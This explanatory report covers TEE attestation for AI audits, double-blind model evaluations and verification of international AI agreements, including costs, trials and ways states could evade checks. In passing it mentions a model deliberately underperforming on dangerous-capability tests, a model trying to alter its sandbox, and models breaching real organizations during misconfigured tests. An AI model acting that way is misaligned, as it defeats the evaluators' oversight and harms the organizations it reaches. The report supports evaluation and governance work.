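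Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves. They consider the design compatible with SEV-SNP but left that implementation for later. They tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table includes the scores from one of these, the knowledge test MMLU.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
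|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| 4 cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| 8 cores without an enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. In the paper, an attested audit costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that ratio matches the cost of four ordinary cores without an enclave. At the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from running the model without a GPU, and the enclave itself roughly doubles the cost. The team expects the overhead to fall to about 5 times with a GPU that supports confidential computing.

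To fit the model into the enclave's memory, the team reduced the precision of its weights to 4 bits. Their protocol lets a developer make this smaller model inside a TEE, which attests that it came from the full one. The developer can then have the small model audited and offer customers the full one. The attestation proves where the small model came from, but not that the two behave alike. In the tests, the full-precision model on the GPU scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU than the small one in the enclave, although the two setups also differed in context length. The rates of toxic answers were closer, at 2.6 and 2.4 percent. A regulator would have to decide how much difference to tolerate, or require a test of the full model.

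The prototype also relies on AWS, which supplies both the hardware and the signature. An auditor could repeat the test on several vendors' TEEs and accept whichever result it trusts. But every additional TEE would receive a copy of the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any one could expose both. The design also relies on memory encryption to stop adversaries with physical access, an assumption that the interposer attacks on AMD and Intel servers have since weakened.

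Running a benchmark in a TEE does not make it a better test. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, and the TEE would then sign a misleading score. The audit also measured only the model, not the system prompt, tools and memory that the purchasing agent adds.

### Trials between organizations

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined, the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) tried an evaluation of this kind on AMD hardware. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the setup as a container on Microsoft's Azure, protected by SEV-SNP, with an Nvidia H100 GPU. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and the data. Anthropic and AISI both reviewed and approved the code before the real files entered the TEE.

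The "real" files were stand-ins too. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call, and the transfers and computation took only 71 seconds of that. The participants spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial is therefore little evidence of how the process would perform with a large model, but it suggests that approval will take longer than computation when the test is small.

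Two years later, Google DeepMind let outsiders test a proprietary model with secret questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model that has already seen the test questions to a student who has seen the exam beforehand. The research institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that the benchmark organization MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or the responses. The trial ran on an Intel server with TDX and an H100, so it is evidence for the general approach but not for SEV-SNP in particular.

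The code posed a harder problem than the data, because each side needs to know what the other's code will do with its secrets, but that code may itself be a trade secret. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list can include functions that multiply matrices, but not ones that open a network connection. The evaluator can then accept code it hasn't fully read, because the hidden parts can't call any function that could send its prompts out.

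Google couldn't fully meet this condition. Gemini's software uses proprietary functions, and the team judged that replacing them all would take too much engineering work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also can't reproduce individual builds of the guest's operating system, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Google's own service signs and verifies the attestation report.

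These exceptions matter because Google owned the model, the cloud and the verification service. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that a TEE is safe unless the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer collude. That makes sense when the provider has no stake in the test, but here Google had one. The evaluators had better protection than an ordinary API would have given them, since Google would have received those prompts as plain text, but they still had to trust Google on several points. The 2024 trial divided the roles better, because Microsoft ran the cloud and owned neither the model nor the questions. Combining that division with a real model and an independent verifier would give an auditor much stronger evidence.

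A TEE removes one reason for a developer to refuse an outside test, but the developer can still refuse. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had previously worked together.

Trask, Messing and colleagues also speculate that attestation could make tests of dangerous capabilities safer. They write that if a model tried to alter its sandbox, the TEE's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But a launch measurement doesn't change after the guest starts, so measured software inside the guest would have to detect the tampering and stop the machine.

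Attestation would have helped even less with an evaluation whose approved settings were wrong from the start. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. An attestation report would probably have confirmed the configuration without showing that it was wrong, though this is an inference and not a finding of any investigation. If the reference value came from the faulty setup, the measurement would have matched, and the verifier would have learned only that the test environment had started as its operators specified. Somebody would still have had to read the specification and notice that it let the models reach real systems. Once the specification was corrected, attestation could have shown that the corrected version had started.

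### What regulators have to work with

Official bodies are studying this kind of verification, but there is little sign yet that they accept an attestation report as proof that an AI system complies with a rule. Schnabl and colleagues note that several laws and policies already require audits, and suggest that future legislation might explicitly endorse or encourage attested audits. They expect this to help regulators with small budgets, because the developer would pay for the TEE and computing time.

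The US standards agency, NIST, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the data owner's test material. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards and recommendations. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board describes verification as a way to check independently how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. Neither the NIST project nor the brief requires regulators to accept a particular kind of evidence.

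According to SC Media's summary of an article in The Register, Germany's federal office for information security (BSI) is among those who question whether confidential computing can deliver digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data and systems. Confidential computing still requires trust in the hardware's manufacturer, and when a German authority checks an SEV-SNP report, the certificate chain ends at AMD, an American company. This concern about dependence on foreign suppliers doesn't settle whether a German regulator should accept a report as evidence about an AI agent.

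A public authority can also have to prove what software it used. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* applies confidential inference to public funding, where applicants may want to know that the agency used the approved model on their proposal. It cites a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an Intel TDX guest and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt. An applicant could check the versions used for a decision against such a list without seeing the model.

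If a regulator required only "a valid attestation report", any program on any genuine AMD server could meet the requirement, so it would not establish what software an agent runs on. The rule would have to name the measurements the regulator accepts and who reviewed the software behind them. It would also have to set out how the minimum firmware version is raised when researchers find a new flaw, and what happens to approvals based on older reports.

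### When a state owns the hardware

International agreements on AI would be the hardest case, because a state that wants to cheat may own the servers, control the buildings and employ the staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. One such rule might require developers, before they release a powerful model widely, to test how useful it is for making weapons of mass destruction. States would declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for, and a verifier would check these declarations.

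Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into four tasks. The contribution of attestation differs greatly between them.

| Task | What attestation can contribute | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Check that declared work happened as described | Signed records that link a model or an output to its code and data | Hardware that the state can't subvert, or a second computation to compare |
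| Check that the declared work follows the rules | Proof that an agreed test ran on the declared model | A test that measures the right thing |
| Find undeclared work in known data centers | Complete records, but only if the chips can't run without making them | Network monitoring or power measurements |
| Find hidden data centers | Nothing, unless chips refuse to work without permission | Records of chip sales, inspections, informants and intelligence |

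For the first two tasks, the chips could in principle give the most exact evidence, because they handle the code and data directly. With a power meter or a human source, the verifier can only infer what the chips did. But Baker and colleagues have little confidence in the security features of current chips. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. The state being checked also controls the chips' surroundings, and the verifier may not trust the companies that designed or made the chips.

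Repairs would also be expensive. A firmware update may not fix a hardware flaw, and replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, people will still be able to circumvent evidence from the chips themselves, though they say existing features may prove secure enough. They therefore treat such evidence as one of six layers of verification. Two others use separate devices that record network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence.

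A separate device has an advantage over the chip it monitors, because both states can inspect its design and its makers don't have to sacrifice security for speed. But a network monitor could contain a hidden spying function, so the state being checked would want to examine it as closely as the verifier does. Methods that rely on people need the least new technology, but a whistleblower program works only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to report it.

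*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organization FAR.AI, similarly concludes that attestations from inside an adversary's data center are probably not enough on their own against a state. It adds that current confidential computing is generally unsuited to the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful, though not about current hardware. They judge that states can already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They think rules on computation in data centers can't yet be verified, but could be within five years if governments made a serious effort. Even then, they expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to verify, partly because armed forces won't allow close inspection.

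Later, in *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) explains that companies developed existing TEEs for commercial purposes, and that nobody designed them to resist a determined attempt by the United States or China to compromise them. He thinks they are probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. For state secrets, he proposes adding cryptographic commitments and a neutral data center that both states oversee.

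A cryptographic commitment is a short value, much like a digest, that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The scheme works roughly as follows:

1. When the checked state runs a computation, dedicated hardware that the verifier trusts produces commitments to the data involved.
2. The verifier keeps the commitments, from which it can learn nothing about the data.
3. Later, the checked state brings the data to the neutral data center.
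4. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

If the state brings data from a different, harmless computation, the commitments won't match. The verifier can also keep its tests secret, so the state can't prepare a model that passes them but breaks the rule in other ways. The state no longer has sole control of the hardware used for the sensitive analysis, which is the main improvement over an attestation report from its own server. The first step still takes place in the state's data center, so the dedicated hardware there has to withstand tampering.

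### What else was running

An attestation report can show that a certain image started on a certain processor, but it can't show what ran on other machines. A state with 10,000 AI servers could send the verifier valid reports from 9,000 of them and break the agreement by training a prohibited model on the other 1,000. Better protection against forgery doesn't solve this completeness problem, because every report the state sent would be genuine.

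The problem exists even on a single server, because the host can run an unaudited agent in another guest beside the audited one. A guest produces a report only when somebody requests one, and AMD's technology doesn't require an operator to use confidential virtual machines.

Checking declared machines more thoroughly doesn't help much if a state can cheat on undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues estimate a verification system's chance of detecting a violation from its weakest part, because a state will cheat in whichever way is least likely to be caught. If a verifier would detect false declarations 95 percent of the time but hidden data centers only 20 percent, the system has about a 20 percent chance of detecting a violation.

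Random checks also cannot detect a prohibited model if the state never logged its outputs. A verifier can recompute a random sample of a model's logged outputs and compare the results. If 2 percent of the logged outputs came from a different model, a sample of 100 has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). The comparison is also difficult because a GPU can give slightly different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order.

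#### Counting chips and computing time

Baker and colleagues propose to account for all large-scale use of AI chips, since chips are easier to count than data or algorithms. A registry would list who owns the chips, and inspectors could check that none had gone to an undeclared site. Suppose the registry lists a state's 10,000 servers. In a 30-day month they could run for 7.2 million server-hours. If the declared work explains 7 million, the unexplained 200,000 hours equal the full monthly capacity of about 278 servers. That capacity may have been idle, and measuring power use could help the verifier find out.

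Ordinary SEV-SNP attestation reports can't supply these totals because they don't record how long a guest ran. The chips would have to record all their work, with no way to skip an entry. Baker and colleagues suggest that permanent secure boot, which allows a chip to run only approved system software, could make this possible. Permanent secure boot is stricter than SEV-SNP, which by default only lets a verifier recognize an unapproved image after it has launched.

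The processor identifiers in attestation reports could help match a registry to the machines in use. If a registered server never sent a report, the verifier would know which machine to investigate. However, AMD's identifier covers the main processor and not the GPUs beside it, so an inventory of AI chips would need the GPUs' identities too. A registry also can't include chips made or bought in secret, so the verifier would still depend on inspections and intelligence to find hidden clusters.

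*AViD Workshop 2026* mentions another approach that Baker presented there, in which a verifier challenges machines to prove what their memory holds or that they have erased it. This could expose undeclared work on a machine without replacing the data center's hardware, but only if the verifier knows the machine exists.

#### Access only for attested software

A relying party can sometimes avoid the completeness problem by controlling access to something the software needs. If a bank pays only when an attested agent asks, a company's other agents can't make payments through that bank, and the bank doesn't need to know about them. The same approach works for a database or a paid service, where one party can refuse access. It doesn't work if an unapproved agent can do its harm elsewhere, for example through a bank that accepts any valid signature.

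A model's weights can be subject to a similar condition. Anthropic describes its confidential inference as a way to process encrypted data and show that it is readable only on servers that can be proven trustworthy, partly to protect model weights from theft. If a developer distributes weights only in encrypted form, a customer or a thief can't run them outside approved servers. But this doesn't restrict the developer, usually the party that a regulator or rival state wants to check, because the developer trained the model and could have kept a readable copy.

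The same idea could apply to the chips. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that won't run prohibited work, or that slow down unless they regularly receive a license confirming that their recent work followed the rules. A secret cluster of such chips would soon be of little use, even if nobody found it. Whoever issues the licenses could also switch off another country's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. The states would first have to find the factories that make AI chips and ensure that they build in these restrictions, and perhaps also track down older clusters whose chips lack them.
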